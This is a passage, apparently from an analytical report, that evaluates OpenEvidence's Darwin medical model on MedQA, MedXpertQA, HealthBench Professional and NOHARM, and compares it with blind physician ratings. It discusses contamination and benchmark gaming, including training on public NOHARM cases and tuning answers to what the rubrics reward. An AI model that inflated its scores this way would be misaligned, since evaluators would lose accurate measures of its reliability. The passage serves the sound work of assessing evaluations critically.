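A model that has seen the question about the jittery newborn may have learned to match this case to "an excess of insulin-producing cells". It can then pick the right option without working out that insulin hardly crosses the placenta, and it gets the same point as a model that did work this out. The difference would appear only with a new patient whose case looks similar but has another cause.

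The general-purpose models have had the same opportunity as Darwin to see MedQA, so contamination casts more doubt on how well all four scores measure medical ability than on Darwin's lead. The lead would be in doubt if Darwin's training had included more exam material than theirs, and OpenEvidence has not disclosed Darwin's training data.

Researchers can rarely search the training data of a commercial model, so they look for traces of contamination in other ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tried three of these on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects from law to medicine:

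- A scan for matching text found that 13.8% of 513 questions were contaminated.
- Rewording 100 questions so that they referred to their subject indirectly lowered the scores of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average. The loss in law and ethics was 19.8 points.
- In the last test, the researchers hid one of the answer options and asked the models to fill it in. They flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as at least partly familiar.

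The estimates differ widely because each method detects something different. A text match shows that a question was available to learn, but not that a model learned it. A reworded question can be harder as well as less familiar, and a model can sometimes work out a missing answer option from the others.

For medical exams, Nananukul and Kejriwal went further and hid the entire question. They gave each of the twelve models only the answer options and asked it to write the original question. An LLM judge, a model that grades answers in place of a person, then decided whether the two questions matched. The 2,576 questions came from MedQA, a set of Indian entrance exams called MedMCQA, and the exam-preparation site Medbullets. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed the most, at 26.8%, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna at 25.9%. The weakest model reconstructed 9.3%.

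Some of this is inference rather than memory. If the four options shown for the newborn question included insulin crossing the placenta and an excess of insulin-producing cells, a good medical student could guess that the patient is a baby with low blood sugar and a diabetic mother. On average, the accepted reconstructions contained only 18.5% of the original's words, so the models were rarely reciting.

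The models averaged 88.4% accuracy on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Part of this gap must exist because easier questions are also easier to reconstruct. Even if memory explained all 7.4 points, it would add only about 2 points to the overall score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions. That is a small part of a score in the nineties, and most of the models' correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct. But 2 points is more than twice the difference between the best and worst of the four models on Darwin's test.

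The questions that OpenEvidence removed offer another way to check for memorization. When the official answer is wrong, a model that reasons well should disagree with it, so a high score on the MedQA questions with label errors would suggest that Darwin had memorized the answer key. Darwin's answers to those questions would therefore be more informative about contamination than its answers to the 660 sound ones.

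### What happens when researchers alter the questions

A model that understands a question should still answer it correctly after small changes that leave the medicine intact. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them, and six models answered both versions of those 68 questions.

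All six did worse on the altered version. The study's two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were DeepSeek-R1, which went from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini, which went from 65 to 54. The other four lost between 18 and 26 answers each, and the weakest fell from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on familiar answer patterns.

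The change also makes the questions harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In the original newborn question, a model only has to judge an excess of insulin-producing cells more likely than the alternatives. In the altered version, it has to be confident enough to reject the mother's insulin, the infection and every other listed cause, even though the question asks for the "most likely" one. No physicians answered the altered questions in the study, so we don't know how much a person's score would fall. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none could search the literature. The scores of the two that reasoned at length fell least, which is encouraging for newer models.

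Removing the answer options is a bigger change. When Nananukul and Kejriwal asked twelve models for free-text answers to the 2,576 questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points. MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only two medically specialized models in the study, lost the most, falling 40.0 and 37.6 points.

This shows how much the options help, but it doesn't mean the models lack half the knowledge. Some exam questions make little sense without their options, such as one in MedMCQA that asks for "the true statement" about a baby molar. Other questions have several good answers. A model that attributed the newborn's symptoms to "low blood sugar" would be right but wouldn't match the official answer. The grading seems sound, since an outside expert, a licensed veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 of the LLM judge's verdicts. Darwin also saw the options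 during its test, so its score measures its ability to recognize the right answer rather than produce it unaided.

Gentler changes have had smaller or less consistent effects. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) reworded questions from MedQA and another diagnostic set without changing their meaning, and gave them to 16 open models. Some models' answers were more stable than others', and medical training gave no consistent advantage. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), rewriting the terms in a question made little difference on average, but in one MedQA case, renaming the diagnostic tests kept models from connecting the question with its options.

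Changing the order of the answer options can also affect a model's score. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found the largest effects in small models and in one leading model, Grok 4. On M-ARC, a small benchmark, Grok 4's scores varied by up to 11 points when the order changed and by only 2 points when it stayed the same, according to Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*.

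M-ARC is designed to be difficult for models that match patterns instead of thinking about the patient. Its cases resemble familiar exam questions, but the familiar answer is wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, its creators' paper, reports that physicians did much better than the LLMs of the time, including OpenAI's o1, and that the models were overconfident in their wrong answers. In *Medmarks*, which covers models up to early 2026, the average score on M-ARC was still only 37%, although this average includes many small models.

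New questions avoid some of these difficulties because nobody has to distort them. Medbullets was one of the three sites MedQA drew on, but the Medbullets questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study appeared from April 2022 onward, after MedQA's publication. Every model did worse on them than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7% on MedQA and 89.1% on the newer questions. Contamination of MedQA doesn't clearly explain the gap, because the best models could reconstruct the newer questions at least as often. The newer questions may be harder, since they come only from the clinical parts of the exam, Steps 2 and 3.

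Models also do well on exams unrelated to MedQA. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested them on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2% correctly, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 were less than two percentage points behind. Memorizing American practice questions probably doesn't explain these scores. Leading LLMs evidently have the textbook knowledge that licensing exams test, even if they apply it less reliably when the form of the question changes.

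None of these studies included Darwin, but approved researchers could easily repeat them with it. The Bedi test would be a good start because a clinician has already approved the altered questions.

### Whether MedQA is still worth using

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Benchmark makers now largely agree that MedQA is saturated. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, a database entry for 1,000 of the questions, marks them as saturated. Warner and colleagues say that most of MultiMedQA, a collection of medical benchmarks that includes MedQA, is saturated because it mainly tests recall of basic knowledge. Their 61 models averaged 78% on MedQA, so the test can still separate weak models from strong ones. Sophont, the company behind *Medmarks*, recommends MedXpertQA, a harder multiple-choice test on which the average was about 24%.

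Nananukul and Kejriwal found that all twelve of the main models they tested, including an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, correctly answered the same 668 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. About half the test therefore no longer distinguishes a small, older model from the best current ones. They recommend keeping such benchmarks but adding private questions, releasing new ones on a fixed schedule, and separately reporting results on questions newer than the models' training data. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative, MedEvalArena, whose questions researchers can regenerate when the old set no longer distinguishes between models.

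Small differences between scores near the top of the scale can still matter, because they can hide large differences in reliability. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% makes only a tenth as many errors, and that difference matters for a service that answers tens of millions of questions a month. But 660 questions are too few to measure it. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sound questions, all answered correctly.

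Exam knowledge also matters because many clinicians ask OpenEvidence about fields other than their own, and a licensing exam covers most of medicine. A model that confused the causes of low blood sugar in newborns would be unsafe however well it did on rare diseases. Passing MedQA is therefore a minimum requirement rather than a great distinction. The benchmark is still useful for checking that a new version of a model can answer the questions the old one got right.

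For medical students, answering exam questions is the actual task. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE* reported that the company based its free 2025 explanation model on the argument that students need to know why an answer is correct to learn the subject. That model cited sources such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* to support its explanations. Students can't ask Darwin their own questions, but they can learn from the explanations that OpenEvidence is publishing for Darwin's MedQA answers.

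These explanations may be more useful than the score. They cover the questions that no model missed as well as the disputed ones, so outside physicians can do the review that OpenEvidence left out. If Darwin repeated a mistake in the answer key, it had to justify a medically wrong answer in its explanation, and a specialist should be able to see that. Physicians wouldn't have to read all 660 explanations. If they checked 300 at random and found no bad ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the explanations are bad.

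Even a sound explanation is limited evidence of how a model reached its answer, because an LLM that remembers an answer can also write a convincing argument for it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that clinicians may take an explanation as proof that the model made a valid inference, and proposes rewording the case or adding irrelevant details to see whether the explanation holds up. For the newborn, one could replace the mother's diabetes with a healthy pregnancy and leave the rest of the case unchanged. If Darwin still blamed the mother's high blood sugar, its original explanation would have been correct but not based on her diabetes.

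## Darwin on three harder benchmarks

MedQA was too easy to separate the four models that OpenEvidence tested. OpenEvidence also ran the models on three benchmarks that leave more room for differences. Darwin scored highest on all three, by much wider margins than on MedQA:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Darwin | Best comparison model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | picks one of ten answers to a specialist exam question | 72.8% | 65.1% | 7.7 points |
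| HealthBench Professional | writes an answer, which an LLM grades against a list of criteria | 82.7% | 70.6% | 12.1 points |
| NOHARM | writes advice on a patient, which an LLM checks for potential harm | 87.2% | 74.0% | 13.2 points |

Fierce Healthcare names Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 as the next-best models, so GPT-5.6 Sol apparently never came second.

### How OpenEvidence ran the comparison

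Outside groups created the benchmarks, but OpenEvidence ran the tests itself. It ran the comparison models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, at their providers' default settings. They had no web search or other tools, and no special prompts or instructions on what a good answer should contain. Developers often let customers choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and the default is not always the longest setting. These models' scores may therefore understate what they can do.

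It is unclear whether Darwin could search the medical literature during the tests. Search is central to OpenEvidence's other models, so it probably could. In that case, Darwin's lead reflects the company's library as well as the model.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much web search helps. The researchers, nearly all of them at Google, turned the clinical reference work *BMJ Best Practice* into 3,200 patient scenarios. Seven Gemini models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, wrote a plan for each patient, and an LLM judge decided whether the plan followed the reference work. Web search raised the share of plans that followed it by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Having a model write four drafts and merge them into one added 2.2 points, and the two methods together added 2.8. On a separate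 set of scenarios about recently changed guidance, search added 4.6 points.

Giving a model the right document helped far more than letting it search the web. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 83.1% to 96.2% when the researchers gave it the exact section that covered the case. On the scenarios about changed guidance, every model scored lower with an outdated edition than with no document.

An ordinary web search would therefore probably have closed little of the gap between Darwin and the comparison models. Access to a well-chosen library of guidelines might explain much more of it, if Darwin's search engine usually finds the right passage. Clinicians would benefit from Darwin's better answers whether they came from the library or from a better model, but only a better model would be an advance in medical reasoning. OpenEvidence could separate the two effects by running Darwin again with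 its search turned off.

OpenEvidence, quoted by TechTarget, cautioned that the benchmarks test models working alone, whereas clinicians use these tools to support their own judgment. The company prefers to judge an answer by whether it helps a physician make a better decision.

### MedXpertQA

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) created MedXpertQA, a multiple-choice test like MedQA but with questions selected for difficulty. They wanted to replace older exam benchmarks such as MedQA, on which OpenAI's o1-preview had already scored 96%, and to include specialties that licensing exams barely cover. Their sources include the USMLE, its counterpart for osteopathic physicians, and the board exams of 17 American specialties.

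They began with 26,675 text questions and first removed those that people found easy. For most questions, they knew what share of human test-takers had chosen each option, and they used these shares to calculate a Brier score:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of options, *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i*. A higher score means a harder question. Suppose 40% of people answer a four-option question correctly. If the other 60% spread evenly over the three wrong options, *B* is 0.12. If they all choose the same wrong option, *B* is 0.18. Unlike the percentage of correct answers, the Brier score therefore reflects whether one wrong option is especially tempting.

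This step left 5,013 questions, and a second step removed those that were easy for AI. It used eight models, some basic and some advanced. Each basic model tried every question four times, and a question was removed if any basic model got it right all four times. Questions that all eight models got wrong were kept. This left 2,612 questions.

The researchers then removed near-duplicates and had two LLMs reword the remaining questions, so that a model could not rely on recognizing text it had seen in training. The LLMs also wrote additional wrong answers to bring each question up to ten options, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 10%. Finally, licensed physicians reviewed every question and corrected or deleted the faulty ones. This left 2,455 questions, of which five serve as worked examples and 2,450 make up the text test. A second part of MedXpertQA uses images.

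Darwin's 72.8% on the text test corresponds to about 1,784 correct answers, against about 1,595 for the best comparison model. A lead of 189 questions doesn't depend on how a reviewer rules on a handful of them. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If one treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is:

√(0.728 × 0.272 / 2,450 + 0.651 × 0.349 / 2,450) ≈ 0.013

The 7.7-point lead is almost six times as large. It is the clearest evidence that Darwin answers exam questions better than the comparison models, at least as OpenEvidence ran them.

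It is harder to say how far Darwin is from a perfect score. Questions with wrong answer keys look difficult, so choosing difficult questions also selects these, and the physicians who reviewed MedXpertQA probably did not catch them all. Some of Darwin's 666 misses may therefore be correct answers. The newly written wrong options add another risk, since an LLM can write one that is also a defensible answer.

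The rewording protects against contamination only temporarily. Zuo and colleagues released the benchmark in January 2025, and any model trained since then could have seen the reworded questions.

### HealthBench Professional and grading by rubric

Clinicians don't give OpenEvidence a list of options, so a test of written answers is closer to how they use it. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores written answers using rubrics, which are lists of criteria each worth a number of points. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HealthBench Professional is a newer, smaller test based on chats that clinicians had with AI models.

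A criterion might award points for naming the right drug or take points away for dangerous advice. The score for one answer is:

score = (total points of the criteria met) / (total of all positive points)

Take the earlier question about a patient with pneumonia and a tracheostomy, and suppose the patient takes valproate for seizures. An invented rubric could look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
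|---|---|---|
| Recommends a drug that works against *Pseudomonas* | +8 | yes |
| Advises an airway culture before the first dose | +5 | yes |
| Mentions checking for drug allergies | +4 | yes |
| Says when to reassess the treatment | +3 | no |
| Recommends meropenem without warning that it lowers valproate levels | −6 | yes |

The answer earns 8 + 5 + 4 − 6 = 11 of 20 possible points, or 55%. With a warning about valproate, it would have scored 85%. Either version would have received full marks on an exam question about the best antibiotic, so a rubric captures more of what matters to the patient. A rubric also depends more on who writes it, because an answer earns nothing for points the writers didn't think of. Longer answers also have more chances to meet a criterion.

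Physicians could apply such a rubric themselves, but it would take a lot of work. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench to evaluate AI*. An LLM judge applies them instead. It receives the conversation, the answer and the criteria, and decides whether the answer meets each one. This is easier than answering the question, because the physicians have already decided what a good answer contains. The judge only has to recognize, for example, that "send a tracheal aspirate" counts as advising an airway culture.

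OpenEvidence used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and ran at least five trials. Averaging over trials reduces the effect of random variation in both the model's answers and the judge's scores. An LLM judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Anthropic makes both Claude Opus 4.8 and Darwin's competitor Claude Fable 5, so this bias would more likely have helped Fable 5 than Darwin, unless Darwin is itself built on a Claude model. OpenEvidence has neither confirmed nor ruled that out.

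Darwin scored 82.7%, 12.1 points ahead of the best comparison model. OpenEvidence used 410 of the 525 tasks, leaving out the 115 with multi-turn conversations. If Darwin had only matched its closest competitor on those 115, it would still lead by about 9 points overall. It would have to trail by 43 points on them to lose the lead.

The missing tasks also matter because a good clinician asks for important details that a question leaves out, and only a conversation of several turns shows what a model does with the reply. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the models HealthBench first tested were unreliable at seeking missing context and at handling emergencies, and that their performance fell by a third in the worst case. An average over five trials hides that kind of unevenness. OpenEvidence could show how consistent Darwin is by also reporting the lowest of its five scores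 on each task.

### How NOHARM measures harm

NOHARM is narrower than HealthBench Professional, which rewards good answers in general. It measures the harm that could come to a patient if a physician followed the model's advice exactly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark for *First, do NOHARM* from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the patient's record.

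The researchers selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed enough details to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then picked ten variations of each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. The original cases and their 1,000 variants make up a benchmark of 1,100 items. The variants test whether a model's advice stays the same when the description of a patient changes slightly.

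In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the judge found no errors in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion after preventive medication, which Wu and colleagues present as an example of a weaker response.

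To build the rubrics, eight LLMs proposed both good and bad actions for every case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action independently, which gives 12,747 ratings. They used a scale from 1 to 9, on which 9 means that the patient clearly needs the action and 1 means that it is clearly harmful:

| Rating | Type of error | Potential harm | Weight |
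|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | omission, if the model leaves it out | severe | 24 |
| 8 | omission | moderate | 8 |
| 7 | omission | mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | none; the benefit is uncertain | none | 1/3 |
| 3 | commission, if the model recommends it | mild | 1 |
| 2 | commission | moderate | 8 |
| 1 | commission | severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. Otherwise it drops to moderate.

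The main result is the severity-weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines two measures. Precision falls when a model recommends things it shouldn't, and recall falls when it leaves out things the patient needs:

- precision = (weight of the appropriate actions recommended) / (weight of all rated actions recommended)
- recall = (weight of the appropriate actions recommended) / (weight of all appropriate actions)
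- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at a different dose, gets half credit.

For example, suppose a patient with a bladder infection needs an antibiotic (weight 24), a urine test (8) and advice on when to come back (8). A model recommends the antibiotic and the test, omits the advice, and adds a scan the patient doesn't need (1). Its precision is 32/33, or 0.97, its recall is 32/40, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.88. If it had included the advice but omitted the antibiotic, its F1 would have been only 0.56, with the same number of errors.

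Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose one for which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. A model's rank is therefore more meaningful than its exact score, and the weights don't mean that a severe error is 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one.

### What the NOHARM study found

Wu and colleagues studied 20 LLMs and four specialized clinical tools that use RAG. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst model's advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) had reported a similar pattern in March, with omissions making up 76.6% of errors.

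Omissions are hard to notice in practice because everything in the answer can be correct. A physician who reads that the melanoma patient should get her next infusion may well object, but could easily miss that an answer rightly stopping the infusion leaves out the allergist.

The percentages are calculated as if the physician did everything the model recommends and nothing else, so they do not estimate how many patients AI injures. The judge also often counts an action as omitted when an answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told.

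As a group, the specialized tools had lower rates of severe error and higher F1 scores than the best general-purpose models. Their scores also fell less when Wu and colleagues changed irrelevant details of a case. In the *Nature Medicine* comparison, by contrast, general-purpose models did better. The two studies used different tests and partly different products, so both results can be correct. A tool designed to give physicians complete advice has an advantage on a benchmark where most serious errors are omissions, but that design helps little on a multiple-choice exam.

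The earlier OpenEvidence product was among those tested. Fortune (2026) reported that Ask, an AI assistant from the physicians' network Doximity, placed first. Doximity announced the result under the headline *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Mullie, 2026). Any lead among the specialized tools was small, however. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe error rates among the four they tested in full.

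They also tried having one model review or merge the answers of others, which helped only if the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams that mixed models from different developers did better than a model that reviewed its own work, probably because different models make different mistakes. This gives some support to Nadler's idea of having several AI specialists deliberate over a patient, but it also suggests that specialists built on the same LLM would gain less from deliberating.

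### Darwin's score on the public cases

OpenEvidence tested Darwin on the 30 public NOHARM cases. Darwin's severity-weighted F1 was 0.872, and the best comparison model scored 0.740. This is Darwin's largest lead on any of the four benchmarks.

Darwin's lead is less surprising because OpenEvidence compared it only with general-purpose models, and Wu and colleagues had already found that specialized tools outperform those models on NOHARM. The result therefore doesn't show whether Darwin is better than Doximity's Ask, or even than the earlier OpenEvidence product.

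The lack of special prompts probably also widened the gap. Wu and colleagues tested each system with no special prompt and with prompts that asked for a complete recommendation in 200 or 500 words. The prompts raised the scores of general-purpose models and lowered those of specialized tools, which probably have similar instructions built in. OpenEvidence therefore tested its competitors in the condition that suits them least. A prompt alone probably would not close the gap, since the specialized tools scored higher as a group under every prompt, but it might well reduce the gap below 0.132.

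Thirty cases is also a small sample. Each has ten variants, for a total of 330 public items, but a model that misjudges a patient tends to misjudge the variants too. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the results within a case are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For 30 cases with 11 versions each, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision is:

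*n* = 330 / (1 + 10*ρ*)

Wu and colleagues report *ρ* between 0.5 and 0.85, so the 330 items provide only about as much information as 35 to 55 independent cases. A lead of 0.132 is still probably too large to be luck, but the true difference could easily be several points larger or smaller.

Darwin's severity-weighted precision was 0.9. Together with the F1 score, this gives an approximate recall:

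recall = (0.872 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 − 0.872) ≈ 0.85

Like nearly all the models in the NOHARM study, Darwin is therefore somewhat more likely to leave out something important than to recommend something harmful. By weight, it missed about 15% of what the patients needed.

Darwin's precision is lower if every recommendation counts equally, because its unnecessary recommendations carry less weight, on average, than its appropriate ones. They are like the unnecessary scan in the bladder infection example, which lowered the weighted precision only to 0.97 but would lower the unweighted precision to 0.67. A model that tries to be thorough will rarely miss the essential action, but it will naturally add some that the patient doesn't need.

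This trade is sensible for safety, and the weights favor it, because one severe omission counts as much as 24 unnecessary, mildly harmful recommendations. But the physicians who rated the actions considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost. A hospital that followed all of Darwin's advice might order many tests of little value, which would barely affect the weighted score.

### Public and private cases

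Wu and colleagues published only 30% of their cases and kept the other 70% private, so that developers could not train a model on the whole test. To see what cheating would look like, they put the public cases and the experts' recommendations into the prompt of Gemini 3.5 Flash and told it to use them where they applied. They also trained a small medical model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, on the 330 public items. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones.

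None of the models in the study itself showed this gap. Their scores on the public and private cases had a correlation of 0.95, so a public score is a good guide to the private one for a model that has not trained on the public cases.

Darwin could be such a model, since the public cases and their rubrics appeared on 16 June 2026, eleven weeks before OpenEvidence released its results. Its score of 0.872 is well short of perfect, so it evidently didn't memorize the answers the way the two experimental models did. A milder form of the problem is harder to rule out. A developer who studies the public rubrics will notice how often they reward counselling and follow-up, and can instruct a model to mention both every time. This would raise the score without any memorization, including on the private cases, because the same physicians rated them in the same way. It might even make the advice more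 useful.

A test on the private cases would show whether Darwin has memorized anything. Clinicians and data scientists at Stanford and Harvard established ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, in 2024, according to AMBOSS, which sells its own clinical tool. ARISE lets developers submit a model for automatic testing, according to the page for its *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. To take part, OpenEvidence would have to give the testers access to Darwin but would not have to make it public. No score for Darwin on the private cases was publicly known by early December 2026.

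### Newer scores

Darwin's lead on two of the benchmarks lasted less than three months. On 29 November 2026, the medical information company Medscape announced that its Clarus model had scored 88.6% on NOHARM and 85.0% on HealthBench Professional, against Darwin's 87.2% and 82.7%. The announcement, carried by PMLiVE as *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*, compares Clarus with the highest published scores of competing models, which it gives as 86.2% for NOHARM and 69.2% for HealthBench Professional. Both are below Darwin's scores, so the comparison evidently leaves Darwin out. With Darwin included, Clarus leads on HealthBench Professional by 2.3 points rather than 15.8.

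Even those 2.3 points may not be a real difference. Medscape, like OpenEvidence, announced its own results, and it is unclear whether Medscape used the same 410 tasks, the same judge or the same 30 NOHARM cases. A stricter judge or harder tasks could easily change a score by that much. The 86.2% is still useful because it shows that at least one other competitor was within about a point of Darwin on NOHARM.

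OpenEvidence's comparison does not include the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, or Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both came out in November. Without scores for these models on the same tasks and from the same judge, Darwin's margins show only its lead over the competition as it stood in early September 2026.

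## Blind comparisons of answers by physicians

Darwin's benchmark scores come from answer keys and LLM judges. In two studies from June 2026, physicians instead judged answers without knowing which system wrote each one. The two studies reached opposite results. A team at NYU Langone Health in New York found that physicians rated three general-purpose models above OpenEvidence. About two weeks later, a group led by Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general-purpose models. Both studies tested OpenEvidence's product from before the September models.

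### The NYU study

Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and their colleagues at NYU published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on three tests:

- 500 questions from MedQA
- 500 prompts from HealthBench, the rubric-graded benchmark from OpenAI, all needing only a single reply
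- 100 real questions that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during their work

Physicians rated the answers only on the third test, where the team also included Google's AI Overviews as an example of what any clinician gets from an ordinary web search. The scores below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* and the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' criticisms and the team's replies.

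| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overviews | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), had no physician ratings and tested older general-purpose models. GPT-5 scored 96.2% on MedQA, Gemini 3 Pro 94.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.4%. The two clinical tools have the same MedQA scores in both versions because the team did not ask them the questions again. OpenEvidence's answers date from September 2025 and UpToDate's from November, whereas the published paper uses general-purpose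 models from February 2026. On MedQA and HealthBench, OpenEvidence was therefore compared with models about five months newer. The physicians' ratings do not have this problem because the team put the 100 real questions to every system in February.

The HealthBench scores changed between the preprint and the published paper, although the tools' answers apparently did not. OpenEvidence fell from 74.3% to 62.6%, and UpToDate from 75.2% to 61.3%. Only GPT-4.1 graded the answers for the preprint. For the published paper, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded them, and the majority decided. If nothing else changed, the new grading procedure lowered OpenEvidence's score by about 12 points. That is as large as Darwin's lead on HealthBench Professional, so scores from different grading setups aren't comparable.

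### What the NYU physicians disliked

Twelve US physicians rated the answers to the real questions. Three of them rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 ratings (100 questions × 6 systems × 3 physicians). They scored clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4, and flagged any harmful or invented content. The systems did not differ significantly in how often their answers received either flag.

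OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If its overall rating is an unweighted average of the four scores, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. The team described OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable to the other systems' and concluded that its "weakness was communication, not knowledge". The paper's title suggests a much harsher finding.

The physicians' written comments complicate it, however. They could leave a note with any score, and a reviewer persuaded the team to sort the 101 notes attached to scores of 1 or 2. A note could count under several headings:

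| Complaint | OpenEvidence | All six systems |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete clinical content | 15 | 55 |
| Left out something critical for safety | 12 | 33 |
| Disorganized or hard to follow | 13 | 18 |
| Factual error | 4 | 20 |

OpenEvidence had about as many factual errors as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had three each. But it accounted for more than a third of the omissions that mattered for safety. Poor organization could explain those only if the physicians overlooked something in a confusing answer. The counts are only a rough guide, because notes were optional and the team chose the categories after reading the notes.

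### Agreement and refusals

The NYU physicians often gave the same answer different scores. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. It was between 0.10 and 0.20, so the physicians disagreed only 10% to 20% less than they would have by chance. Most disagreements were small, with 89% to 95% of scores within one point of each other. When the team asked only whether an answer was acceptable (3 or 4) or not (1 or 2), its adjusted measure of agreement rose to between 0.55 and 0.83. This means the physicians agreed about 78% to 92% of the time.

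Individual ratings were noisy, but the noise largely cancelled out in the averages. All twelve physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools, so the order of the two groups is reliable for these questions and raters. Kendall's *W*, which measures how similar several rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.651. With twelve raters, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.62 between two physicians' rankings.

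Refusals may have lowered UpToDate's average score more than OpenEvidence's. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the real questions, compared with 6% for Google's AI Overviews and 1% to 3% for the others. The team reported refusals separately, as a sign of how a system handles uncertainty, and left them out of its error analysis, but they could still have counted as very bad answers in the average scores. If the physicians gave each of UpToDate's refusals the lowest score, its actual answers averaged (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81 ≈ 3.68, slightly above Gemini's 3.62. The same correction would raise OpenEvidence's average by at most 0.07, leaving it behind all three general-purpose models.

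### The study of questions from OpenEvidence users

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The question set, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions from 30 specialties. Physicians asked, for example, how soon after delivery a woman with prediabetes should have her blood sugar rechecked, and what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a lung mass. OpenEvidence has since cited the study as the standard for judging clinical tools.

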